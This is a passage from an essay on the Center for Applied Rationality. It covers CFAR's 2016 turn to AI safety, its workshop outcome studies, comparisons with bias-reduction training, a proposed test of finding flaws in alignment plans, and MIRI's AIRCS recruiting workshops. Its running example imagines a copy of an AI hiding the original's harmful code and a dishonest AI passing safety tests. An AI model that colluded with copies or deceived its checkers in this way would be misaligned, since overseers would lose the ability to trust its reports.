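CFAR also borrowed circling, a group exercise in which people tell one another what they notice and feel in the moment. Adam Scholl, another staff member, explained that staff tried it because many promising people around CFAR were bad at imagining how the person they were talking to felt, and he suspected that early research intuitions are often wordless in much the same way as a sense of someone else's feelings. Ben Pace, a regular at CFAR events, had found circling useful, but he objected that CFAR wrote down too little of what it learned for outsiders to tell whether such techniques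 worked. Scholl conceded that, for a while, CFAR had employed a few people who seemed to like circling mainly for its own sake.

### A declared focus on AI safety

CFAR presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would help people think better whatever they wanted to achieve, but some of its staff had a cause in mind from the beginning. The first training camps in 2012, when CFAR was still legally part of MIRI, included one or two classes on AI safety. CFAR soon dropped them, but Salamon still considered AI risk when deciding whom to admit. She also wanted to teach Bayes' theorem partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. Leah, an instructor for a year, could tell that some colleagues were there to reduce existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or its future. She wasn't, and told people that she taught "defensive driving for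 your brain".

On 3 December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on the relatively small groups working on existential risk. She wanted to reach AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. She argued that AI safety suffered more from poor collective reasoning than from a lack of supporters. CFAR would therefore try to improve how people think, alone and together, rather than spread conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Someone who knows only the conclusion can't tell when it stops applying, so this aim was fairly close to teaching problem-finding.

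Her slogan for it was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. As a commenter pointed out, lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score would mean making forecasts worse.

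Nine days later Salamon answered her critics in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She said CFAR was too small to do everything and would choose its students by asking who could do more for AI safety if they reasoned better. She promised to give students information they would want, even if CFAR thought it would lead them to the wrong conclusion, to introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion, and to avoid methods that would work less well if students knew about them. She admitted that she had "goofed this up" with Julia Galef and Michael Smith, who had joined her in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization.

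A lawyer who had attended one of the first camps in 2011 made the fullest case against the change. He argued that people who work and socialize almost entirely with others worried about AI will be tempted to develop only the methods of reasoning that support that worry. Students would learn underdeveloped methods, and CFAR would miss techniques that only people who think differently would discover. He also thought AI risk gave CFAR no way to see whether it was succeeding, because only experts can judge progress on it, whereas anyone can check the global temperature. He wondered how many experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failing if it had trained the best of them.

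One reply was that people can make plans that depend on one another when they know everyone around them is committed to AI safety. Another was that AI risk is important enough to work on even without clear feedback, and that anyone who missed having a neutral organization could start one. The lawyer was also disappointed by how little the community had achieved, and a defender pointed to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders had attended CFAR workshops. Its conference had led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. The pledge was a substantial achievement and shows that CFAR's network could raise concern and money, but it is weak evidence about whether CFAR's alumni reasoned better.

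The lawyer's first worry looks weaker in hindsight. Sabien wrote the handbook in 2016 and nobody has substantially updated it since, so the new focus can't have shaped much of it. It's also hard to see how a trick for remembering to open a website favors AI safety over any other cause. The lawyer's second worry has held up better, because the engineer's pre-mortem also fails for lack of feedback.

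Another commenter, who agreed that AI safety was important, feared that guests would feel more pressure to defer to the community on this instead of thinking it through. Salamon replied that the general workshops would continue, because she valued an independent community of people doing varied things and CFAR still needed the income.

Others doubted that general thinking skills would help AI experts much. One argued that knowledge of the subject matters far more, and that AI specialists should work with philosophers. In reply, someone told a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist known for his work on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. He and a team of experts were writing a textbook on judgment and guessed they would finish in about two years. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that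 the others had needed at least seven years. The team carried on, and the book took eight. The story shows that experts do fail to apply what they know to their own plans. But if years of studying an error didn't protect Kahneman from it, a class at CFAR's four-day workshop may not do much either.

The commenter also criticised the classes, saying that people around CFAR practised judging ideas much more than having them. The commenter described a friend who had proposed founding a country by hauling nuclear power plants to Antarctica and melting the ice. The commenter thought this was a stupid idea, but about six months later the same friend thought up a profitable business. Finding problems takes a similar willingness to sound silly, since someone has to think of two programs covering for each other before anyone can judge whether it would happen.

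### What Andrew Critch took away

The LessWrong user Raemon later talked with Andrew Critch about his experience and published notes of the conversation as *CFAR Takeaways*. Critch was most enthusiastic about the inner simulator, which he said had helped with "everything in life forever". He had assumed that intuition both raised questions and answered them. A colleague's class taught him that he could decide when to ask his intuition a question, and get answers that deliberate reasoning would not have produced.

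He had less luck teaching people to use numbers. Guests rarely worked out how much time a small annoyance took, although ten minutes a day comes to about sixty hours a year, enough to justify spending a whole working week removing it. Comparisons with familiar things, such as likening a one-in-fifty chance to a deck of cards, helped a little, but telling people to round to simple numbers didn't. He was also surprised by how little many guests seemed to want anything.

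Critch did better with Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats a person's conflicting motives as separate parts, each with its own worries. When someone insisted that a problem couldn't be solved, he would ask to speak to the part that thought so. He tried this with about a hundred people and thinks it failed with perhaps two. This is his own recollection, and some participants may well have been too polite to tell a founder that his exercise hadn't helped. He also found that timing mattered, because someone who gets nothing from goal factoring in February may need it in August but by then believe it doesn't work for them.

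Raemon asked Critch which skills a person needs to be generally competent, and Critch listed 19, including logic, curiosity, impulse control and the ability to fall asleep. Someone could have all 19 and still approve the plan to have a copy check the original's code. Critch wasn't optimistic about taking anyone from none of the skills to all of them, but he had some hope of finding people with 17 and teaching them the last two. He said CFAR's fee, which he remembered as $4,000, had been a pretty good filter for finding such people, because those who thought the workshop a good deal at that price probably had most of the skills already.

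## What CFAR's studies found in its participants

To distinguish the effects of its workshops from the existing traits of people who paid to attend, CFAR needed to compare participants with similar people who did not attend. It did this on a very small scale in the summer of 2012.

### Fifteen participants and seventeen controls

CFAR randomly chose which of a group of applicants would get a place at its first workshops. Fifteen did, and 17 served as controls. Both groups filled out surveys before the workshops and again about a year later. The participants' income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen.

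Random admission removes the selection effect on average, but with only 32 people, the groups can still differ a great deal by luck. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With groups of 15 and 17, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true effect is about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above 84% of the others. It would detect a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations less than a third of the time, and a small one of 0.2 less than a tenth of the time. To detect the small effect 80% of the time, CFAR would have needed nearly 400 people in each group. Comparing people with their own earlier answers helps, but not nearly enough to make up for the small sample.

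The experiment therefore counts against the idea that the workshops transformed people's lives, but it can't distinguish a useless workshop from a moderately useful one. CFAR's staff knew this, and said they had asked a few people many questions to find out which effects to test properly later.

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's research associate Dan Keys reports that participants in the same experiment gained in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle whatever problems come up. Both gains were significant at the stricter 1% level. Keys warns that a small study with many questions is likely to produce false positives and exaggerates the effects it does find. In a simple comparison of groups this small, a difference must be nearly a full standard deviation to pass the 1% level, so a modest effect can pass only if chance inflates it. When Keys measured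 the same traits in a much larger group, self-efficacy rose by 0.16 and emotional stability by 0.13.

CFAR promised to publish the details of the 2012 experiment but still hadn't done so three years later. Its staff said they had thought the results uninformative, and admitted that not publishing them was a mistake. A member of a comparison group said the silence made them trust CFAR's next study less.

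### A year after the workshop

CFAR dropped the control group for its next study. Keys explains that random admission is expensive because CFAR would have to find people who want to attend and then keep them away for a year. He surveyed participants about a week before their workshop and again roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who answered the first survey, from workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 answered the second. Their average age was about 27.

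The table gives the main results as effect sizes. A positive number means an improvement, and an effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the group's pre-workshop scores.

| What Keys measured | Change after about a year (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
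| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Efficiency at work the day before | 0.21 | No |
| Growth mindset (belief that one can change) | 0.07 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

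Happiness passed the test with 0.19 while efficiency failed with 0.21 because people's answers about how happy they are change little from one survey to the next. That makes a small shift easier to detect. Their answers about how efficiently they worked the previous day vary much more, depending on the day.

The largest effect comes from four questions about how people carry out projects. Participants rated how regularly they planned specific tasks, thought in advance about obstacles, looked up what others had done, and finished. The question about obstacles, which is the closest to Murphyjitsu and problem-finding, showed the biggest rise, at 0.48. But this shows only that participants said they thought about obstacles more often, which they could do without identifying any new ones.

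Participants also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They didn't hear about more techniques than before, but they tried more of them, and a larger share worked. They felt motivated for 63% of their working time, up from 56%.

Income and hours worked stayed about the same. A year is a short time to raise one's income, and Keys points out that working longer isn't clearly an improvement. Openness didn't change either, which matters more here because the trait includes intellectual curiosity. Keys looked separately at openness to ideas and also found no change. Participants didn't have more conversations about their own biases, the traits they could improve, or strategies for getting things done.

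Whether effects of this size are impressive depends on the comparison. In a LessWrong discussion of the results, a commenter objected to calling effects between 0.2 and 0.5 small when the workshop takes four days. He argued that if a $4,000 workshop made men taller by that much, which he put at 0.8 to 2 inches, millions of them would join the waiting list. The example is good, but height is easier to measure than conscientiousness, and wanting to please the organizers cannot change a participant's height.

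### Puzzles with right answers

Keys did include some questions that participants couldn't improve on simply by feeling better about themselves. They covered four errors of reasoning:

- poor calibration, when someone's stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right
- anchoring, when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it
- framing, when the form of a question changes the answer
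- failures of disjunctive reasoning, when someone doesn't work through each possible case

He feared that people would do better the second time just because they remembered the questions, so he gave each question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which halved the size of each group. He couldn't detect the first three errors in his participants even before they attended, so there was nothing for the workshop to reduce.

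The remaining question was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

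Before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% afterwards, but the difference wasn't significant. With about sixty people in each group, the data were consistent with anything from a drop of eight percentage points to a rise of 26. To reliably detect a true rise from 34% to 43%, Keys would have needed about 450 people in each group.

This is unfortunate because working through both cases helps in checking an alignment plan. The engineer in the pre-mortem could have caught the problem with her alarm log that way. CFAR's participants were already good at the puzzle. Overall, 39% solved it, compared with 14% in the published study that Keys took it from. But 46% of LessWrong users solved it in a 2012 survey, so the community seems to have attracted people who are good at such puzzles, whether or not they took a workshop.

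### Keys's doubts about his own results

Keys discusses four ways the study could have shown improvement even if the workshop did nothing. He takes them seriously, and some of his answers are better than others.

One objection to the study is that participants may have given the answers they thought sounded good. Keys, its author, replies that they had the same reason to do so before and after the workshop, and may even have tried harder to impress CFAR before they arrived. He also notes that established scales agree with other evidence. For example, people's scores on the happiness scale match what their friends say about them. He is more worried about questions where the workshop itself teaches which answer is desirable, such as those on thinking ahead about obstacles and having helpful emotions. The study's two largest effects were on measures that include these questions.

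A control group that stayed at home wouldn't solve this problem, because its members wouldn't have learned which answers CFAR likes. Friends' opinions could help, and CFAR asked two friends of each participant to fill out surveys before the workshop and about a year later. In December 2015 it expected to publish the results within weeks, but it does not seem to have published them.

His second worry is attrition, since 31% of the people who took the first survey never took the second. If none of them changed, the true effects would be only 69% as large, and the 0.45 for projects would fall to 0.31. The effects could be smaller still, because people whose year went badly may be especially unlikely to fill out a survey about it. Keys reasoned that people who never replied were probably more like those who replied late than those who replied at once, so he combined the measures that had improved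 into a single score and compared early and late replies. The first tenth to reply had improved much more than everyone else, but the scores declined little after that. Extending the trend to the people who never replied lowered the average only from 0.54 to 0.51. CFAR also followed up with people from the last two workshops who hadn't replied, which raised the response rate for those workshops to 88%, and their average was also 0.54. Together, these checks are a convincing answer to the worry about attrition. Because Keys built the score from measures he already knew had gone up, it is a poor guide to how well the workshop worked, but it is fine for comparing early replies with late ones.

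Some evidence suggests that participants weren't simply improving anyway. Keys cites research showing that happiness and emotional stability don't usually rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year, far less than the 0.24 he found. The time between the two surveys varied from about six months to more than 18 months. If participants had been improving steadily, those with longer gaps should have improved more, but they didn't.

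This evidence counts against slow, steady growth. It doesn't rule out that some people signed up for a workshop because they had just resolved to sort out their lives, and might have changed within six months anyway and then levelled off. Ordinary life changes can also look like effects of training. Satisfaction with romantic relationships rose by 0.15, but people with partners were no more satisfied than before. The share of participants with a partner had grown from 58% to 67%. The workshop may have helped with that, but people in their twenties tend to find partners anyway.

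The last doubt concerns regression to the mean. If people sign up for a workshop when they feel unusually stuck, many will feel less stuck a year later whatever happens in between. Keys points out that many participants signed up months in advance, so some of the rebound would have come before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether people tended to arrive at a low or a high point. Five colleagues answered on a scale from −10 to 10, and their average was 0.4, slightly on the high side. But all five stressed that they were guessing, and their answers ranged from −4 to 3. This is weak evidence against regression to the mean, especially for the drop in feeling stuck, which is what one would expect if people had come at a low point.

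A comparison group would have helped with both of these last problems, even without random assignment. A LessWrong commenter suggested using people who had wanted to come but had a scheduling conflict, though CFAR thought there would be too few of them. CFAR also considered newsletter subscribers and rejected applicants, but decided against using either group in this study.

The workshops probably made many participants somewhat happier and better organized. Results on the established scales suggest this, as do the two gains from 2012, and Keys dealt well with attrition. No one yet knows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

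### What CFAR didn't measure

The 2015 study mostly measured competence, one of three qualities CFAR had said in 2013 that it wanted to develop. The others were a desire to do good and epistemic rationality, which CFAR described as forming fairly accurate beliefs, especially when data is limited, when people are tempted to fool themselves, or when the conventional wisdom is wrong. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in an alignment plan is usually in at least two of these situations. Keys states that the study did not focus on how well people form beliefs or on their effect on the world, although CFAR cared about both.

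In 2012, CFAR interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and rated how well they reasoned. The ratings were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews after the workshops and dropped them from later studies. After turning to AI safety, it ran a program in September 2016 to help machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. A year later, CFAR wrote that it had difficulty assessing how well the program had worked. By then it was also counting alumni who had gone into AI safety, but none of its published studies appears to have tested problem-finding.

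The surveys weren't much use for improving the classes either. Keys, posting on LessWrong as Dan from CFAR, explained that the established psychology measures mainly served to check that the workshop was doing something. Results arrived months later, and it took several workshops to collect enough data. Even then, nobody could tell whether a new version of the class on trigger-action plans was better than the old one. He said CFAR had kept collecting such data and that he was analysing a couple of years of it. A critic wanted tests of performance as well as surveys, and suggested Raven's matrices, a standard visual-pattern intelligence test. Another commenter replied that attempts to train that kind of intelligence have basically all failed. Keys added that a person could become much better at solving practical problems with little or no change in their score.

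### Training that did reduce errors

Researchers outside the rationalist community have had more success at measuring reasoning, mostly by testing narrower skills. In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 students in other introductory philosophy courses at the same American university. The course taught five rules, including two that anyone at CFAR would recognize, which were to ignore money already spent and to compare a plan with its best alternative.

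The teacher first introduced a rule with an easy case, and students agreed to it. For example, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day, and decides that chocolate causes acne. Practically everyone sees the mistake. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed in harder cases, such as arguments about capital punishment, where students tended to miss the same mistake. When they did, the teacher reminded them of the rule they had accepted.

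Students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 for no reason to 7 for a very strong reason. In one question, a man has paid a nonrefundable $500 deposit on a beach house but now realizes he would much prefer the mountains, and students rated the deposit as a reason to go to the beach. Their average rating fell from 5.37 before the course to 1.41 by the end, an effect of 2.01 standard deviations, while students in the other courses stayed at about 5.5. The effects for three other rules ranged from 0.91 to 1.42 standard deviations. The fifth rule concerned the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. The course made no clear difference on it because most students already knew the belief was false.

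Bishop and colleagues also checked whether the students had just become suspicious of everything. In one question, crime fell by 3% after a country passed a new law, which is weak evidence that the law worked. A second version added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without the law, which strengthens the argument. Trained students became much more critical of the first version and only slightly more critical of the second. Anyone testing alignment researchers would need a check like this.

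Sixteen months later, the four effects were still between 0.83 and 1.06 on new questions. But only 94 of the 397 students took this last test, and 28 of them had taken the course. Students had also chosen their own courses, though this can't easily explain why one group improved so much from the same starting point. Each test had only one question per rule, and all the tests had the same format. One author had taught the course.

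Bishop and colleagues tested the exact rules that the class had drilled, whereas Keys asked about participants' lives in general. Training usually improves the practiced skill more than it improves life in general, so these numbers don't show that the class worked four times as well as CFAR's workshop.

Bishop and colleagues report that successful training usually has an effect size of about 0.5, and that researchers usually measure it within a few weeks. Besides the philosophy class, they describe one other strong result, in which Carey Morewedge and colleagues used videos to reduce six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes). The effects were above 1 and still held two months later. According to Morewedge's group, training works best when the rules are simple and fairly familiar, the examples are concrete, and students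 get plenty of practice and feedback. CFAR's workshops offered concrete examples and practice, but they lasted four and a half days, and a participant who applied a technique to their own career might not get feedback for years.

The Good Judgment Project tested something closer to CFAR's idea of accurate beliefs. Between 2011 and 2015, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had thousands of volunteers estimate the chances of world events in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government. They randomly assigned some volunteers to training on probability and common errors. Over the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were roughly 6% to 11% better than the untrained forecasters'. The gain is modest, but the training took only about an hour. The questions were about future events, so nobody could have learned the answers in training.

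### How far the training carries over

All three kinds of training show some transfer. The philosophy students recognized a rule in stories they hadn't seen, and the forecasters used general advice on new political questions. Bishop and colleagues also cite a 1986 study in which students who took a statistics class reasoned better about sports. For instance, they were more likely to see that a player with an astonishing first season will probably have a more ordinary second one. The effects were between 0.42 and 0.48.

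In each case, though, people had learned a rule or method and then faced a problem it applied to. Wider transfer is less certain. Bishop and colleagues mention studies suggesting that professional philosophers, who analyse arguments for a living, have biases similar to other people's. They say their own tests can't establish how far their students would apply the rules elsewhere.

An alignment course could probably copy the method with some success. It might teach the rule that a test proves little if a dishonest AI would also pass it, start with an easy case, and then hide the same flaw in twenty plans over a semester. Graduates might well notice the problem with having a copy of an AI check the original's code, which would be a useful skill that goes beyond repeating the argument. But someone had to find this type of flaw before a teacher could turn it into a rule, and the course wouldn't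 show whether its graduates could find a type that nobody has identified yet.

Forecasting tournaments have a similar limit, because the organizers write the questions. A forecaster who is asked how likely a copy is to hide the original's harmful code doesn't have to think of that possibility unprompted.

### How CFAR could have tested problem-finding

CFAR had already used random assignment and questions with known answers, which it also needed for a test of problem-finding. In CFAR's *Surprise as a cue to probability experiment 1*, 101 people estimated facts about Americans that pollsters had already established. CFAR randomly assigned them to three groups to test the surprise question that Murphyjitsu also uses. To test problem-finding, CFAR would have had to replace the facts about Americans with alignment plans.

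The plans could come from researchers who had tried something, watched it fail, and not yet published the result. Participants then couldn't score well by guessing Yudkowsky's opinion, because the failure would be a fact. About half of the plans should have held up in similar trials, to catch people who object to everything. A participant might still raise a valid new objection to one of those plans. To decide whether such an objection was serious, CFAR would need judges who disagree with one another about AI risk and don't know which participants had taken the workshop. Before the main study, it would also have to check that the judges gave similar scores, since its 2012 interviews had failed for lack of reliability.

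The instructions matter as much as the plans, because participants who are told to find the flaw already know that there is one. They could first get an ordinary task, such as estimating the plan's cost and writing a schedule for it, while judges note who raises the problem without being asked. Everyone would then get five minutes to look for flaws, and finally a hint. The second engineer described at the beginning, who saw the worry about ratings only when somebody explained it, would do badly at the first stage and well at the last. If a workshop raised scores only at the last stage, it would have taught people to understand flaws but not to find them. Some plans should also fail in ways that no class had covered, to test whether the skill transfers.

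Applicants who lost the draw could attend a year later, after taking the test. If that was still too demanding, CFAR could have compared the applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of more recent programs, recommends this method because applicants close to the cutoff are probably about equally good. It also warns that a single program has too few of them, so several would have to pool their data. The organizers of one early rationality camp had the same idea and recorded which rejected applicants had come closest to admission.

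To detect a medium effect of 0.5, CFAR would have needed about 64 people in each group, or roughly five workshops' worth in total, which it could easily have managed. But the people who wanted alignment researchers were hoping for a large effect on a few participants, not a medium effect on everybody. Suppose a workshop enables one participant in fifty to find five hidden flaws instead of none, and does nothing for the other 49. The average rises by only a tenth of a flaw. If scores typically vary by about one flaw from person to person, CFAR would need more than 1,500 people in each group to detect the change. Counting the people who found at least five flaws would work better. With 400 in each group, CFAR could expect eight such people in the trained group, which would be clear evidence if there were none among the controls. The 800 people required are fewer than half of those who eventually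 came to CFAR's events.

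## AI Risk for Computer Scientists: teaching and recruiting in one workshop

From February 2018, some of CFAR's instructors also taught people whom MIRI was thinking of hiring. MIRI had started a new line of research in 2017 and wanted to add ten people to its research staff by the end of 2019. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the new work would benefit a lot from a larger team and needed skills that were much easier to hire for. The two organizations ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in 2018 and eight in 2019, each for about 15 people. CFAR spent roughly a third of its staff time on them.

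Participants paid nothing. MIRI flew them to the Bay Area from anywhere in the world and took them to a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. In a September update, MIRI (2018) described the workshops as invite-only and meant for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds. Two months later, MIRI (2018) told donors it wanted people who naturally think in math or code and could match a very good Google programmer. Candidates didn't need a doctorate, a machine learning background or research experience.

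Many participants came from functional programming, a style of writing software that builds programs by combining mathematical functions. MIRI wrote much of its own code in Haskell, a functional language. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who joined MIRI in 2018, went to at least eight of the workshops, partly to learn how to talk about AI safety with people in his field. Despite the workshops' name, mathematicians and physicists came too, and MIRI invited at least one economist.

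Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, handled admissions. He also taught classes at the workshops and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs.

### Four days in Bodega Bay

CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as about half rationality training and half alignment. The rationality half used CFAR techniques such as the inner simulator and double crux. For the alignment half, MIRI lists forecasting, different people's ideas of where the technical problems are, and possible research paths. Staff also presented views from outside MIRI, including Paul Christiano's proposal to have people use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. Salamon said the groups were smaller than at CFAR's other workshops to leave more time for one-to-one conversation. Over time, staff added more material on the mistakes people make when they discuss AI risk in particular.

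The fullest account by a participant is Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop* (2020). Milchior, a French logician, attended while applying for an internship at MIRI. Sessions lasted 70 minutes, and staff taught each one several times a day to a fraction of the participants at a time, so that everyone could join the discussion.

Much of the alignment material covered problems and proposals that other people had already described, a sensible way to introduce a field. But Milchior remembers two sessions in which staff asked participants to come up with the difficulties themselves.

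In one of them, as Milchior recalls, Shlegeris multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire and by the number of living creatures, then compared the result with the number, speed and memory of the world's processors. By these figures, existing supercomputers should have been able to simulate a person, and future ones all of evolution, yet nobody had done anything close. Shlegeris asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Milchior answered that a simulation would have to include the creatures' surroundings and interactions as well as their brains.

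Shlegeris apparently asked questions like this often, and they gave participants practice in finding flaws. But participants knew from the question that the argument had a flaw. The argument was also about when powerful AI might arrive, and a person can be good at criticizing forecasts without being able to see how a safety plan would fail.

In the other session, Salamon asked for every reason why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. Participants suggested that it could speed up the development of dangerous AI, or that some people would panic and be unable to act. The organizers deserve credit for asking for objections to their own project. Milchior offered one more, a theory that he said people there weren't allowed to discuss, and Salamon left it off the whiteboard. He had expected the omission but thought a complete list should include the theory.

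The rationality classes could have provided more practice in thinking about AI problems, because participants could choose to apply each technique to a problem in AI or one from their own lives. Milchior had no idea how to start thinking about a problem in AI, so he picked personal ones, and the instructors usually ran out of time before they had helped everyone. Someone who arrived with a half-formed worry about an alignment plan could have used these sessions to develop it, but a newcomer like Milchior, who most needed help getting started, could go through all of them without trying to think about an AI problem.

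Participants also did a good deal of circling, in two small-group sessions and a long one with everybody. One participant complained that they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. Milchior didn't object, but he couldn't see how anyone would know whether they had done the exercise correctly.

Some of the most useful teaching may have happened in conversation. Shlegeris said in November 2019 that exercises at AIRCS had helped him a lot. He thought much of CFAR's material had a "true form" that was pretty great, and that he had learned it mainly by talking to Salamon, not at the CFAR workshop he attended. This suggests that Salamon taught well in conversation, but such teaching would be hard to repeat with 15 new people every six weeks.

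Milchior asked staff why they thought AI was so dangerous. He granted that AI with the wrong goals would be a disaster, and that even a two percent chance of its killing everyone within a century would justify a hundred researchers' careers, but he wanted to know why they put the chance that high. One person told him that fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current systems from AGI. Others said that progress was very fast, or that if it stalled, somebody would eventually simulate a human brain. Milchior doubted that companies or universities would pay for the decades of basic research he thought this would take. He had the last of these conversations just after the class on double crux, and realized that he was far more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research. The class was meant to teach people to find the belief behind a disagreement, as he had done, though he wasn't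 sure it had helped.

He still left without knowing what a person could do to help. When he asked, a staff member suggested reading the online forums where alignment researchers discuss their work and writing down any ideas he had.

### A class that was also a job interview

Milchior had applied after seeing a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply for jobs at MIRI. He passed an online quiz and then had two calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he wasn't convinced that MIRI's work was important. He pointed out that an organization that depends on donations has a strong incentive to be persuasive, whether or not its beliefs are true. He thought this would end his application, but MIRI invited him to AIRCS and paid him for a two-day programming test.

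Milchior found the workshop harder to handle than the calls. Participants were supposed to work on a real problem from their own lives, and his biggest problem was that he needed a salary. The instructor helping him might also have a say in whether he was hired. In the circles, he felt he had to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for a job. On the last day, staff gave him a feedback form about the workshop, which for him was part of an interview, and he still didn't know the result. Somebody from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to socialize. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI didn't want to go further with him for now.

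Milchior admits that he held things back. During the talk on computers and brains, he had a more basic objection than the one he gave. He thought that technology doesn't work by default, and that however fast computers were, a simulation of evolution would exist only if somebody had a precise plan and put in the effort. He didn't say so, partly because it was hard to put into words and partly because it "probably would not have helped my recruitment either". He also didn't ask why MIRI wanted to hire developers, though he had hoped to find out. On a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris that the workshop would be easier if he already knew he had been turned down, then quickly added that he wasn't asking. He did want to know, but feared that asking would hurt his chances.

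A teacher needs to hear a student's confusions and clumsy objections to know what to work on next, but a student who is also a job candidate has good reason to hide them. This matters more for problem-finding than for most subjects, because new objections often sound clumsy when first stated. Shlegeris had asked for exactly the kind of thought Milchior was having, but the prospect of a job helped keep Milchior from sharing it.

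The people judging a candidate may also mistake disagreement for ignorance. A member of MIRI's staff told Milchior that his questions meant he didn't really understand the risks. That may have been true, since he had only skimmed MIRI's writing, but one reader of his post thought he had understood the arguments rather well and had paid unusual attention to detail. Either way, a candidate who hears from a possible employer that his questions show ignorance learns that agreeing is safer, and a program that rewards agreement will tend to select people who defer.

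Shlegeris replied publicly. He called Milchior a really smart person and a good programmer who had done well on the two-day test. Before the workshop, he had guessed that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI right away, but he thought inviting him was worth the gamble. The workshop convinced him that he had guessed right. He agreed that the double role was awkward and wrote, "I wish I knew how to do it better". He believed he had warned Milchior about it, and Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten the warning.

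Salamon also replied, saying that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program and that it was also a good result if someone joined another organization, came back several times while learning the field, or realized that AI safety wasn't for them. She wrote that staff kept making small changes in response to feedback, but that the process was slow.

Some replies corrected the facts. Milchior had reported that Salamon gave participants a rule against explaining AI risk to people who hadn't asked about it. Salamon and Shlegeris both said that she hadn't meant it as a rule, and she described it as a habit of her own with exceptions. A speaker who had tried to simulate a worm's nervous system denied having been glad that he failed. Milchior was alarmed by how much he had got wrong, but left the post as it was because he thought such misunderstandings were part of the event. MIRI's *February 2020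 Newsletter* (2020) linked to both the post and the staff's replies.

These corrections make Milchior's account of what other people said unreliable. His account of what he held back is more credible, because only he could have known it and it doesn't make him look good. He also wrote that he had appreciated the workshop and that his position differed from the other participants'. One commenter guessed that the job affected him more than it would most people. But MIRI had aimed the workshops at potential hires, so some of the others were probably choosing their words carefully too.

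Combining teaching and recruiting let MIRI get to know candidates better, which CFAR counted among the program's benefits. An interviewer can find out in an hour whether someone knows how to design a data structure, but would have trouble finding out whether they notice problems that nobody has mentioned. Four days of discussion offer many more chances to observe this. Staff could have eased the conflict between the two roles by keeping a candidate's teachers out of the hiring decision, though this would have been difficult for an organization that relied on Shlegeris for admissions, teaching and interviews.

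### Who got jobs

The first hire was Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had spent two years as a software engineer at Cruise, a self-driving car company. When MIRI reviewed 2018, he was the only participant from that year who had joined it full-time. Four others had become interns, about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other safety organizations.

By December 2019, MIRI (2019) had hired eight new research staff, and a ninth was due to start in February, bringing the team to 20. It told donors that it typically found its hires and job-trial candidates through AIRCS, and that it planned ten workshops for 2020. The same month, CFAR reported that MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates. CFAR also counted 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, some at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the research nonprofit Ought, and OpenAI's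 alignment team. Three of the 12, two interns and one full-time employee, had since left.

Sixteen workshops of 15 people each make 240 places, so about one place in twenty had led to a job or an internship in less than two years. This is a decent result for a recruiting program, especially as some people take years to change careers. But it can't show how much the teaching contributed. Milchior applied to MIRI first and went to AIRCS because MIRI wanted to meet him before deciding. If MIRI had taken him on, he would have counted toward this result, even though the workshop would have been the last round of his interviews.

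CFAR thought AIRCS had played a real part in nine of the 12 cases. It also wrote that the workshops seemed to help participants reason better about alignment, but gave no data for this.

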